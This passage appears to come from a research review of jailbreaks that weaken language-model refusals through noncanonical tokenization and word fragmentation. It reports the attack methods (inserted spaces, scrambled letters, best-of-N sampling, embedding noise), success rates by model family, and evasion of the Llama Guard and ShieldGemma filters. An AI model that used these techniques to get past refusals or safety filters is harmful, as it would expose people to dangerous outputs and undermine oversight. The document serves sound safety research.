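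To fix the distance, the method stacks copies of the diagram in numbered layers. A token from the canonical sequence leads to a later point in the same layer, and any other token leads one layer down. A path that starts in layer 2 and finishes the word in layer 0 therefore contains exactly two noncanonical tokens. The word "garden" has three such paths: [gard, en], [g, ar, den] and [gar, d, en]. The method deletes arrows that cannot be part of a complete path.

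To sample tokenizations evenly, the sampler chooses each token in proportion to the number of complete paths that follow it. In the diagram without layers, six of the eleven tokenizations begin with "g", three with "gar" and two with "gard", so the sampler chooses these tokens with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Choosing them with equal probability would give "gard" a third of the samples, although it begins only two of the eleven tokenizations. The sampler can count the paths by working backward from the end of the word, without listing any tokenization in full.

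Sampling is feasible even though the number of tokenizations grows exponentially, because the layered diagram grows much more slowly. Its number of arrows grows at most with the square of the text's length times the size of the vocabulary, and in practice roughly with the square of the length, because few tokens match at any given position. Geh and colleagues built diagrams for the openings of 100 sentences with Llama 3's tokenizer. At 20 characters, the diagrams had fewer than 1,600 arrows, while a 20-character text can have up to 2^19, or 524,288, tokenizations. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same layered diagram for whole inputs. To split individual tokens, it lists the options as a tree, which would grow exponentially for a full question.

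### Whether models still understand the text

For the comprehension test, Geh and colleagues wrote 15 multiple-choice questions with four answers each. Five are easy (e.g. the capital of France), five medium (the capital of the country Georgia) and five hard (the capital of Acre, a Brazilian state). The questions are similar in length because the possible distances depend on it. At each distance, they sampled 128 tokenizations of every question and recorded which answer the model considered most probable. They kept the answers in canonical tokens.

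The test covered Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion. Accuracy fell smoothly in all three as distance increased. This matters for an attacker because a modest change of tokens reduces the model's comprehension only modestly.

With only fifteen questions, each one changes a score by almost 7 percentage points, and guessing would get a quarter of them right. The models also differ in size by a factor of seven, so a difference between their curves could come from size rather than model family. The trend within each model is better supported than any ranking of the three.

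### Whether they still refuse

The compliance test used one harmful request. At each distance, Geh and colleagues sampled 16 tokenizations of it, generated 32 responses to each, and scored all 512 responses with StrongREJECT. Responses to the canonical tokenization tended to score lowest. At large enough distances, randomly chosen tokenizations got harmful answers from all three models.

On Llama 3, the StrongREJECT score rises with distance and then falls. Geh and colleagues suggest that the model gradually loses the meaning of the request, which would lower the score even without a refusal. On OLMo 2, the score seems to keep rising, which they attribute to the model retaining meaning more reliably. They don't point out either pattern for Gemma 2.

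If this reading is right, an attack works best at a distance where refusal has weakened but comprehension remains. A single request only illustrates the idea, because it can't show where that range lies for other requests or how wide it usually is. The tests on full sets of requests, covered under results by model family, are much stronger evidence that the attack works.

In those tests, Geh and colleagues search for the tokenization that makes a chosen complying answer most likely, rather than sampling tokenizations at random. Finding the best one is probably infeasible for long texts, because a similar problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text. (Their project page says that this exact problem was proven NP-hard, but the paper claims this only for a similar one.) They look for a good tokenization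 instead. When the search fails on a request, a tokenization that works may still exist, so the measured success rates are closer to a minimum than to the full extent of the weakness.

### The proposed explanation

A model can understand a request in a non-canonical tokenization well enough to answer it, yet fail to refuse it. Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between pre-training and safety training. They argue that meaning learned in pre-training spreads to many tokenizations, while refusals learned in the much smaller safety phase stay mostly with the canonical one. They conclude that a full solution might require building safety into pre-training.

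The explanation depends on three claims: pre-training produces the broad comprehension, refusal spreads less because safety training is small, and later training is therefore a poor place to fix the problem. Later studies support the first claim fairly well and the other two less well.

In the talk, Geh and colleagues say they do not yet know why meaning spreads to other tokenizations, but they suspect misspellings in the training text. In the toy example, "gardan" becomes the tokens [gard, a, n]. A model trained on enough text with such misspellings would see "gard" in sentences about flower beds and could learn what it means.

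### How well comprehension holds up

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on 20 English benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, mathematics and other tasks. They gave each model the questions split into randomly chosen tokens, and then into single characters. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) did the same for six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its ordinary performance each model kept on average.

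| Model | Study | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zheng and colleagues | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Every model kept most of its performance, even when it received the text one character at a time. The general finding of the 15-question test therefore holds in newer models and on far better evidence. In both studies, performance fell as tokens became smaller.

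The results for OLMo 2 are harder to reconcile with Geh and colleagues, who describe it as the model that retains meaning more reliably. It was the most fragile of the three models, all nearly equal in size, that Zheng and colleagues tested. On an easy science benchmark, random tokenization reduced its accuracy from 85.4 to 48.4 percent, and Llama 3.1's from 91.3 to 78.7 percent. Geh and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter OLMo with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, so OLMo's advantage there may have come from its size. If so, the rising compliance curve needs another explanation, perhaps that OLMo 2's refusals weaken even faster than its comprehension.

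Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust, since their three models rank in the same order on ordinary accuracy and on performance retained. The multilingual results fit this pattern less well, because Gemma-3-12B had the highest ordinary accuracy but Qwen3-8B was more robust to single-character tokenization.

Losses differ greatly between languages, and Ghosh and Jyothi found them greater where the tokenizer already splits words into more pieces. This would be expected if meaning spreads through exposure, because such languages usually have less text in the training data. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. An attacker would have few finer tokenizations to choose from in those languages. They also point out that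 the safety bypass has been demonstrated only in English, and their results do not settle how well it would work in other languages. Weaker comprehension would make harmful answers less useful, but models may also have had less safety training in those languages.

Unusual tokens can even improve a model's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B snippets of code as single characters and asked what they do, its accuracy rose from 68.6 to 82.9 percent. Grouping the digits of large numbers from the right instead of the left raised its arithmetic accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. So distance from the canonical sequence only roughly predicts how well a model will understand a text.

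All of these figures are averages over random tokenizations, but an attacker does not choose at random. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama on questions about the letters in words, using only canonical tokens. Its accuracy was 94 percent on canonical tokens and about 64 percent on random ones. When they searched for the tokenization of each question most likely to produce a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 6.1 percent. The task has nothing to do with safety, but a model that refuses a request in most random tokenizations may similarly fail to refuse it in the one an attacker finds.

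### How models put words back together

*From Tokens to Words* (2024), which Geh and colleagues cite, offers a mechanism for this comprehension. It reports that a model's inner layers gather information from the earlier pieces of a word into its last piece, then retrieve a representation of the whole word from a kind of internal lexicon. But for 23 percent of words made of several tokens, the researchers could never recover the word from the last piece.

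*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports a similar two-stage process in the early layers of twelve models from eight families. The researchers took words that have their own single token and split them into several, as an adversarial tokenization would. They measured success by how closely the result matched the model's representation of the unsplit word. The presence of this process in so many families suggests that current models commonly understand noncanonical tokens, which is one of the two conditions for the attack.

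If the early layers restored every word perfectly, the later layers would receive the usual information and the model should refuse as usual. It often does not, so the restored words are probably close enough to the originals for the model to answer, but different enough to make it less likely to refuse. This is an inference, because neither study tested harmful requests.

### Whether the size of safety training is the cause

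Zheng and colleagues also found that the ability to respond fluently to unusual tokens appeared during instruction tuning, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns from example requests and responses. Models that had only gone through pre-training could not respond coherently to text split into single characters. One, asked for a recipe, began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32 percent of the words in such responses were common English words.

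The pre-trained models did recognize the words. When asked to repeat a word given in noncanonical tokens, the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the chat model 92.0 percent. But when they had to tell a misspelled word from a correctly spelled one in noncanonical tokens, they scored 48.2 and 55.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat noncanonical tokens as spelling mistakes. The pre-trained model imitates the mistakes, while the chat model has learned to answer in clean text whatever the request looks like.

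This supports the claim that comprehension comes from pre-training, and it fits the suspicion about misspellings. It also weakens the claim about size. Instruction tuning uses far less data than pre-training, all of it in canonical tokens, yet fluent answering carried over to tokens the model had never seen in training. A small amount of canonical data can therefore teach behavior that generalizes across tokenizations. If refusing does not generalize as well, the amount of data can't be the only reason.

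A further experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests a possible reason for the difference. They instruction-tuned a small Llama model with and without the markers that separate a user's request from the response. With the markers, 79 percent of the words in its responses to single-character text were common English words, compared with 7 percent without them. Fluent answering seems to depend heavily on these markers, which can stay the same when the request is retokenized. But refusing depends on recognizing what the user wants, which unusual tokens obscure. Zheng and colleagues did not measure refusals, so their experiment does not test this explanation directly.

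### Whether the remedy must lie in pre-training

Steger and colleagues provide some evidence that later training can reach enough tokenizations, contrary to the assumption behind the proposal to build safety into pre-training. They took the same Llama model, which had been pre-trained only on canonical tokens, and fine-tuned it on questions in evenly sampled tokenizations. It scored 69.6 percent against the search that had reduced the canonically tuned model to 6.1 percent, and its accuracy in canonical tokens did not suffer. Using varied tokens in pre-training alone gave only mild protection, although they had the resources to test this only on a very small model with 50 million parameters.

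Ghosh and Jyothi similarly found that fine-tuning on varied tokenizations of English alone made models more robust in other languages. The training can therefore improve robustness in cases it does not cover.

Both studies measured correct answers, and refusals may be harder to repair. A model learning to answer the same question in many tokenizations has one right response to learn, but a model learning to refuse harmful requests in unusual tokens must also keep answering harmless ones in the same kind of tokens, or it will learn to refuse strange input. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with word fragmentation. They found no deliberately fragmented requests in 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets, which is the sort of gap that Geh and colleagues' explanation predicts. But when Li and colleagues retrained models on such requests, the attacks either still worked or stopped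 working only because the models had begun to refuse many harmless requests too.

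## Changed spelling that splits words into unfamiliar tokens

In July 2026, Li and colleagues proposed that altered spelling gets requests past safety training because it fragments words. Researchers had shown the effect well before then.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scrambled the letters inside words, randomly changed capitalization, and replaced some characters with wrong ones. They tried up to 10,000 random variants of each of 159 HarmBench requests, stopping at the first harmful answer. People checked every response that the automatic judge flagged. The attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests with GPT-4o, 78 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024.

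Enough tries would produce some harmful answers even without edits. With 500 tries per request, altered requests succeeded 24 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model, which was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for unaltered ones. Chance also played a part, since a variant that had worked once worked again only 15 percent of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hughes and colleagues also found a regular relationship between success and the number of tries N:

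−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. A fit to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that b is constant. On Qwen models, the corresponding exponent for requests on which every try failed rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. If the exponent does rise with more tries, a fit to a small number of tries will underestimate later success, as Hughes and colleagues found on the models where the attack worked best.

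They argue that the attack works because random edits make a model's possible answers more varied, so some answers escape refusal. On this view, the particular edit matters little. They asked language models to describe how successful variants differed from failed ones and found no pattern connecting the edits to the content of the request. However, asking a model to find a pattern is a weak test, and Li and colleagues tested for one directly and report that it exists.

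### What one inserted space does

BPE merges cannot cross a space. The table shows the five toy merges applied to "garden" with a space, marked by a slash, in each possible position.

| Text | Tokens | Original tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| garden | gar, den | |
| g arden | g / ar, den | gar |
| ga rden | g, a / r, den | gar |
| gar den | gar / den | none |
| gard en | gard / en | gar, den |
| garde n | gard, e / n | gar, den |

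Adding a space to "garden" keeps all six letters in order, and a person can read every version. The effect on the tokens depends on where the space goes. If the original tokens are "gar" and "den", both disappear in "gard en", but both remain in "gar den" because the space falls on an existing boundary. In real vocabularies, a token often includes the space before it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "cat" with its leading space as a single token. The "den" in "gar den" would then be a different vocabulary entry from the "den" in "garden".

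Replacing a letter changes both a word's spelling and its tokens, so either change could explain a weaker refusal. Inserting a space avoids most of this problem, but not all of it, because the space is a new character and makes the text look mistyped.

With spaces in chosen positions, the logit gap turned negative on at least 80 percent of the requests that each model had initially leaned toward refusing. Li and colleagues point out that their search was designed to reduce the gap, so its success doesn't show why the gap fell. For that they rely on a chain of separate claims:

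- An edit breaks a safety-related word into unfamiliar tokens.
- The model's late layers then produce a weaker signal to refuse.
- The model still understands the request, because pre-training included messy text.
- It does not refuse, because safety training included only clean text.

### Which edits change the logit gap

To find out where edits matter, Li and colleagues replaced each letter of up to 50 HarmBench requests with about 26 alternatives, one at a time, on four models. All 520,232 replacements changed the tokens, which was guaranteed because one token sequence can't spell two different texts. The effect on the logit gap is more informative.

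| Model | Replacements that moved the gap by more than 1 | Positions where at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 24.9% | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18.9% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.3% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 35% |

A shift of 1 is small compared with the average gaps of 9 to 16 in finished chat models, so a single-letter edit will rarely turn a refusal into compliance. Several edits together can, as in one example on Qwen-3-4B where eight inserted spaces lowered the gap from 23 to −5.

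Effective replacements cluster in certain positions. On Llama-3.1, only 35 percent of positions had at least one, whereas an even spread would give a position with 26 alternatives a 97 percent chance of having one. These sensitive positions make up more than half of the text on both Qwen models, so Li and colleagues go too far in describing them as a small fraction.

They also report that the gap barely changes at 75 percent or more of the positions in neutral words. If this means that no replacement mattered at those positions, it is hard to reconcile with the table, because safety-related words would have to make up at least half of the average request on Qwen-3-4B for the total to reach 63 percent. The 75 percent figure probably describes the average replacement at each position, not the most effective one.

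The sensitivity of a request's tokens also predicted whether a best-of-N attack would succeed, with a rank correlation of 0.45 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This correlation is moderate, and much of the variation in success has other causes.

In tests on Qwen-3-4B with 20 random variants per request, scrambling letters turned the gap negative on 88 percent of requests, replacing letters with digits did so on 65 percent, random capitals on 41 percent, and random spaces on 29 percent. Li and colleagues argue that this order supports their account, because scrambling reliably destroys tokens while many random spaces land on existing token boundaries. But scrambling also distorts the text the most, so the order would be the same if distortion alone weakened refusal.

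Scrambling was also among the least effective edits when a judge looked for fully harmful answers. It produced one for 1 of 200 requests, compared with 6 for deleted letters. These numbers are too small to rank the edits, but they suggest that scrambling often confuses the model instead of getting it to comply.

### Safety-related and neutral words

The strongest evidence for the first link comes from a test that altered only one word at a time. Li and colleagues had Gemini label the words in 200 HarmBench requests as safety-related or neutral, without showing it any gap measurements. They then created up to 200 variants of each request, changing either a safety-related word or a neutral one, and counted a variant as successful if the response contained no refusal keywords.

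| Model | Safety word, 1 try | Neutral word, 1 try | Safety word, 200 tries | Neutral word, 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 6.7% | 2.8% | 34.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.9% | 6.3% | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 1.8% | 47.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 40.9% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.1% | 11.4% | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5.1% | 1.9% | 30.4% | 12.1% |

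Safety-related words succeeded more often than neutral words on every model, even with one try. At 200 tries, their success rate was 1.3 to 3.1 times the rate for neutral words. Li and colleagues summarize the advantage as 1.2 to 1.9 times, which does not match these figures. The difference was largest on Llama-3.1, at 27.6 points, and smallest on Mistral, at 16.2 points.

The percentages seem to be shares of the requests that each model refused without an attack. Mistral's 74.3 percent matches 78 of 105 requests, but no whole number of requests out of 200 gives that percentage. The published confidence intervals assume 200 requests and are therefore too narrow. Corrected intervals for Mistral would overlap, although a 16-point difference would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

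The advantage held on only four of the six models when a judge looked for harmful content. Mistral showed no difference, and on Qwen-2.5-72B neutral words did slightly better. Editing the central word of a request can hide its topic, which would reduce both refusals and useful answers.

The test shows that refusal depends more on some words than on others, but not that their tokens are the reason, because the edits also changed the spelling. To address this, Li and colleagues ran a control on Qwen-3-4B with eight types of edit that used unusual Unicode characters to add tokens next to a safety-related word without splitting it. These edits changed the logit gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for inserted spaces that split the word.

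Splitting words with spaces had 2.2 times the effect of the Unicode edits, which still had an effect while leaving the words whole. Both measurements include changes in either direction, so they count edits that made refusal more likely. Without results from other models, it is unclear whether the ratio would be similar in Llama, Gemma or Mistral.

### Where the refusal signal weakens

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a list of numbers at every token's position, called the residual stream. The numbers at the last position determine the first word of the answer. Because the layers all add to the same list, researchers can estimate how much each one contributes to the logit gap.

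In all five models that Li and colleagues examined, most layers pushed toward complying, but a few in roughly the last 30 percent of each model pushed toward refusing strongly enough to outweigh them. One late layer in Qwen-3-4B added 53 points to the gap. The estimates for individual layers accounted for 65 to 87 percent of the total gap, and the rest came from interactions between layers, which simple addition misses.

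Finding the layers that favor refusal does not reveal where fragmentation interferes with them. For that, Li and colleagues used activation patching, which transfers part of the model's internal state from one run to another:

1. Run the model on the clean request and save its internal state after each layer.
2. Run it on the fragmented request, whose gap has turned negative.
3. Repeat the fragmented run, but replace the state after one layer with the saved clean one.
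4. Measure how much of the original gap returns.

Restoration = (patched gap − fragmented gap) / (clean gap − fragmented gap)

If the clean gap is 15, the fragmented gap is −1 and the patched gap is 7, then restoration is 8/16, or 50 percent. A layer's own contribution is its restoration minus the previous layer's. The table gives the largest contribution in each model, with 95 percent confidence intervals based on 20 requests.

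| Model | Layers | Layers that favor refusal | Largest contribution from patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 36 | 28–35 | layer 19: 38% ± 21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 22–26 | layer 19: 30% ± 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 24–30 | layer 34: over 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20–31 | layer 14: 23% ± 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 22–31 | layer 9: 20% ± 18 |

Li and colleagues' estimates of each layer's contribution place the disrupted signal in the last 30 percent of layers. Their abstract credits this finding to activation patching, but patching points to earlier layers in every model except Gemma. Both results could be right if fragmentation damages information in the middle of the model that later layers need to produce a refusal. The intervals around the contribution estimates are so wide that a different layer could easily have the largest contribution.

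Another set of patching results casts more doubt on the location, because it contradicts the published description of the method. On Llama-3.1, patching any of the first 12 layers restored about 100 percent of the gap, while patching layers 25 to 28 restored only about 4 percent. But the method as described replaces the state at the position where the answer begins, so late patches should restore almost the entire gap, since the model has few layers left in which to undo them.

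A drop in attention does not explain the weaker signal either. Attention is how a layer draws information from other tokens. When words were fragmented, the gap fell on all five models, but late layers' attention to safety-related tokens fell only on the Qwen and Gemma models, by 11 to 29 percent. It rose by 9 percent on Llama and 18 percent on Mistral.

### The missing training examples

Li and colleagues considered whether the problem might come from weak associations that rare tokens retain from pre-training, with safety training playing little part. They reject this explanation because their comparison of models before and after safety training showed that most of the refusal signal appears only afterward. But that comparison used intact requests, so it can't show why fragments fail to trigger the signal. Weak associations could still be part of the reason.

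Their explanation is that safety training contains no fragmented requests. They scanned 30,000 public examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails and found no deliberately fragmented requests. The scan looked for digits inside words, runs of short fragments separated by spaces, and capitals in the middle of words. In a check on artificial examples, it caught all the digit substitutions and 99 percent of the mixed capitals.

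It was less reliable for inserted spaces, catching every request with ten but only 53 percent of those with six and 30 percent of those with three. Li and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacks that reliably turn the gap negative use at least ten spaces, but their own example on Qwen-3-4B needed only eight.

The scanner also did not check for scrambled words, missing letters or ordinary typing errors, which break words into unfamiliar tokens just as deliberate edits do. Safety datasets may well contain many accidental misspellings. If they do, the claim that models learned to refuse only clean text is too strong, and the datasets would mainly lack heavily altered text. The scanned datasets are also stand-ins for the safety training data of these five models, which their developers have not fully released.

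### Whether models understand the fragments

To test comprehension, Li and colleagues gave each model 20 fragmented safety-related words and asked what each one referred to. Qwen-2.5-7B identified 60 percent, Llama-3.1 45 percent, Mistral 40 percent, Qwen-3-4B 35 percent and Gemma-3 30 percent. Gemma-3 got 6 of the 20 words right, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. Li and colleagues did not test intact words for comparison. Scores this low are weak support on their own for the idea that the models understand fragmented requests, although a full sentence would give them more context.

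Experiments that leave the text unchanged but split it into unusual tokens are stronger evidence that models put broken words back together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) add to this evidence in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters and recovered 51 to 97 percent of the original tokens from the models' internal states, depending on the model and the questions. Removing the recovered words from the early layers sharply reduced accuracy, so the models were using the rebuilt words to answer.

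Splitting words into single characters reduced accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points in Qwen-2.5-7B and 4 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B, but by 31 to 36 in Llama-3.2-3B. Yang and colleagues recovered a larger share of the words from Llama than from Qwen, so that share does not explain the difference. Timing may explain it, because Llama rebuilt only about a quarter of the words in its early layers, and removing words that it rebuilt in later layers made little difference to its answers. Llama was also the smallest of the three models. Heavy fragmentation may therefore leave some small models unable to give a useful harmful answer even if they don't refuse.

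### Whether any unusual input would weaken refusal

Another possible explanation is that many kinds of unusual input disrupt refusal, and fragmented words are just one of them. The best-of-N results give this some support, because the attack also works on images and audio. Hughes and colleagues put requests into images with varied fonts, colors and positions, and into recordings with altered speed, pitch and background noise, without changing the spelling of any word. With 7,200 tries, the image attack succeeded on 56 percent of requests with GPT-4o, and the audio attack succeeded on 59 to 87 percent across four models.

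Text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks on the same models. On GPT-4o, the text attack reached 87 percent with the same number of tries. Fragmentation might explain the difference, but the image and text edits also differ in strength, and on Gemini 1.5 Pro the audio attack beat the text attack by 10 points.

In a closer test, Biroli added random noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into before its first layer. Every word kept its ordinary tokens, but the noise still produced apparent jailbreaks on safety-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. On Llama-3.1-8B, raising the noise by about 30 percent increased the share of flagged responses for the typical request from zero to 18 percent.

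Most of these flagged responses were probably harmless. When people reviewed a sample from Qwen-2.5-3B, they agreed with only 14 percent of the main judge's flags, but with 88 percent of those that a stricter judge also raised. Counting only responses that both judges flagged as harmful, 361 of 400 AdvBench requests still got at least one in 10,000 noisy tries. Refusal can therefore fail without any change of tokens, though both judges flagged only about one response in 800.

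Biroli also ran the edits from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on the same Qwen model. A five-parameter statistical model fitted both the character edits and the embedding noise, but with different parameter values for each. This is compatible with a shared cause but not strong evidence for one, since a flexible formula can fit two different processes.

The location of the refusal signal does not distinguish between the two explanations either. In all five models that Biroli tested, the internal state at 80 to 95 percent of the model's depth best predicted whether a noisy request would succeed. Li and colleagues located refusal in much the same region. Late layers may determine whether a model refuses, regardless of what disturbed the input.

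Under the simplest form of the rival explanation, it should not matter which word an attacker edits. The comparison of safety-related and neutral words is evidence against this, as is the clustering of sensitive positions. Neither result rules out a narrower form, in which any change to an important word weakens refusal, whether or not the word's tokens change. Only the Unicode control addresses that possibility directly, and it covers one model.

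Adversarial tokenization shows that unusual tokens can weaken refusal without a visible misspelling. But Zheng and colleagues found that models treat such tokens much like spelling mistakes, so the two explanations may overlap. Splitting an important word could be an especially effective way to disturb a signal that is already fragile.

A more decisive control would compare two misspellings of the same safety-related word, one with a space at an existing token boundary and one with a space inside a token, like "gar den" and "gard en". Both would look equally mistyped, but only the second would break up the original tokens. If the second weakened refusal much more across several model families, tokenization would be the likely cause. Another control would add embedding noise only to safety-related words and then only to neutral ones. If the words sensitive to splitting were also sensitive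 to noise, their importance to the request would explain the pattern without fragmentation.

Li and colleagues worked only in English, so other languages could provide a further test. If fragmentation is the main cause, inserted spaces should weaken Qwen's refusals much less in Tamil and Bengali than in English, because Ghosh and Jyothi found few larger tokens to break in those two languages.

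## Results by model family

Researchers have tested adversarial tokenization on three model families and word fragmentation on four. Both attacks weakened refusal in every family tested, but by very different amounts. How vulnerable a family looks depends heavily on the attack and on what the researchers counted as success.

### Adversarial tokenization on three models

For each model and request, Geh and colleagues searched for a noncanonical tokenization and generated 32 responses to it. The table compares these responses with responses to the canonical tokenization, using the average StrongREJECT score and the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of responses rated extremely harmful.

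| Model | Requests | Score, canonical | Score, adversarial | ASR, canonical | ASR, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | AdvBench | .023 | .275 | 1.1% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3 | Malicious | .176 | .517 | 5.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 | MasterKey | .272 | .451 | 9.7% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 | AdvBench | .020 | .150 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 2 | Malicious | .042 | .104 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 | MasterKey | .219 | .290 | 7.4% | 11.5% |
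| OLMo 2 | AdvBench | .015 | .214 | 0.3% | 10.8% |
| OLMo 2 | Malicious | .036 | .238 | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 2 | MasterKey | .231 | .370 | 8.5% | 13.4% |

The attack raised both measures in all nine cases. By both measures, Llama 3 was the most vulnerable model on every request set, followed by OLMo 2 and then Gemma 2.

The effect on Gemma 2 was small in practical terms. On the Malicious requests, the number of extremely harmful responses rose from 3 to 46 out of 3,200, compared with a rise from 164 to 1,261 on Llama 3.

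The published standard errors are probably too small. If they were correct, every increase would be far too large to be due to chance. In the worst case, where a model gives 32 equivalent responses to each request, the true standard errors would be almost six times as large as the published ones. The increase for Gemma 2 on MasterKey's 45 requests could then be due to chance, but the AdvBench increases would still be clear for all three models.

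It is unclear how much of the order comes from the model family. The jailbreak test probably used the same versions as the comprehension test, where Llama was the smallest model and OLMo the largest. If so, the smallest model was the most vulnerable and the largest was the second most vulnerable, so size alone does not explain the order. But a test with one model per family can't separate the effects of size, tokenizer and safety training.

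The search may also have affected the results. To save computation, it covered only a random sample of the nearby tokenizations at each step, so it may have missed better ones. If it came closer to the best tokenization on Llama 3 than on Gemma 2, part of the difference between their results would come from the search rather than the models.

### Comparison with other attacks

Geh and colleagues ran three other attacks on the same models and requests, both alone and combined with adversarial tokenization. The attacks were GCG, the FFA template attack, and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to write text that goes before and after the request. In the table, the StrongREJECT score for each attack alone is before the arrow, and the score for the combination is after it.

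| Model | Requests | GCG | AutoDAN | FFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | AdvBench | .073 → .113 | .060 → .099 | .022 → .041 |
| Llama 3 | Malicious | .311 → .417 | .173 → .235 | .159 → .233 |
| Llama 3 | MasterKey | .258 → .315 | .146 → .169 | .211 → .244 |
| Gemma 2 | AdvBench | .170 → .167 | .429 → .390 | .109 → .250 |
| Gemma 2 | Malicious | .385 → .374 | .336 → .406 | .127 → .301 |
| Gemma 2 | MasterKey | .291 → .329 | .294 → .352 | .215 → .330 |
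| OLMo 2 | AdvBench | .044 → .236 | .239 → .670 | .447 → .458 |
| OLMo 2 | Malicious | .070 → .348 | .281 → .697 | .513 → .547 |
| OLMo 2 | MasterKey | .211 → .379 | .360 → .612 | .438 → .485 |

On Llama 3, adversarial tokenization alone beat every other attack and every combination. On AdvBench it scored .275, nearly four times as high as GCG, the next best single attack. On Gemma 2, adversarial tokenization matched GCG on MasterKey but scored slightly lower on AdvBench (.150 versus .170) and much lower on Malicious (.104 versus .385), where it was the weakest of the four attacks. On OLMo 2, FFA beat adversarial tokenization on all three sets, scoring about twice as high on AdvBench and Malicious.

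Adversarial tokenization was the only one of the four attacks that raised the score in all nine cases, though it was not the strongest in general. GCG left MasterKey scores slightly below the no-attack level on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and FFA did not raise scores on Llama 3 at all. On AdvBench, adversarial tokenization's scores also varied least between families. Its highest score was less than twice its lowest, compared with about 4 times for GCG, 7 times for AutoDAN and 20 times for FFA. On the Malicious requests, however, its scores varied fivefold.

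Adding adversarial tokenization to another attack raised the score in 24 of 27 cases. All three exceptions were on Gemma 2. The two declines with GCG are small enough to be chance, but the decline with AutoDAN on AdvBench, from .429 to .390, is too large to be chance. The ASR there also fell, from 49 to 43 percent.

The size of the benefit also depended on the model. On OLMo 2, adding adversarial tokenization to AutoDAN raised the score by more than adversarial tokenization did on its own, and the combination reached .697 on Malicious, the highest score in the study. On Llama 3, every combination scored lower than adversarial tokenization alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training may have included known jailbreaks, whether or not Meta intended it. The text added by GCG, AutoDAN or FFA could then trigger a refusal that adversarial tokenization alone would have avoided.

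Another possible reason is that the combinations reused tokenizations the search had found for the request alone. These may work less well inside a longer prompt, and a search on the full prompt might have found better ones. The combined scores may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve.

### The same tokens against safety filters

A safety filter is a separate model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. Geh and colleagues gave Llama Guard the tokenizations they had found for Llama 3, and gave ShieldGemma those they had found for Gemma 2. Each filter uses the same tokenizer as the corresponding model. The table shows how many harmful requests each filter missed.

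| Filter | Requests | Missed, canonical | Missed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AdvBench (520) | 17 | 84 |
| Llama Guard | Malicious (100) | 9 | 16 |
| Llama Guard | MasterKey (45) | 15 | 25 |
| ShieldGemma | AdvBench (520) | 277 | 329 |
| ShieldGemma | Malicious (100) | 79 | 86 |
| ShieldGemma | MasterKey (45) | 36 | 39 |

Both filters missed more requests on all three sets, although the search never used the filters' outputs. This is a limited form of transfer, between models that share a tokenizer. The increase was clearest on AdvBench, where Llama Guard missed about five times as many requests as before. ShieldGemma missed more than half of the requests even in canonical tokens because it classifies most requests as safe, so the attack had less room to increase its misses.

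An attacker facing both a filter and a chat model has to get past both with the same tokenization. The study reports the two success rates separately, so the rate at which a single tokenization got past both is unknown. It could be well below either rate if the chat model often refused the tokenizations that got past the filter.

### Word fragmentation and harmful answers

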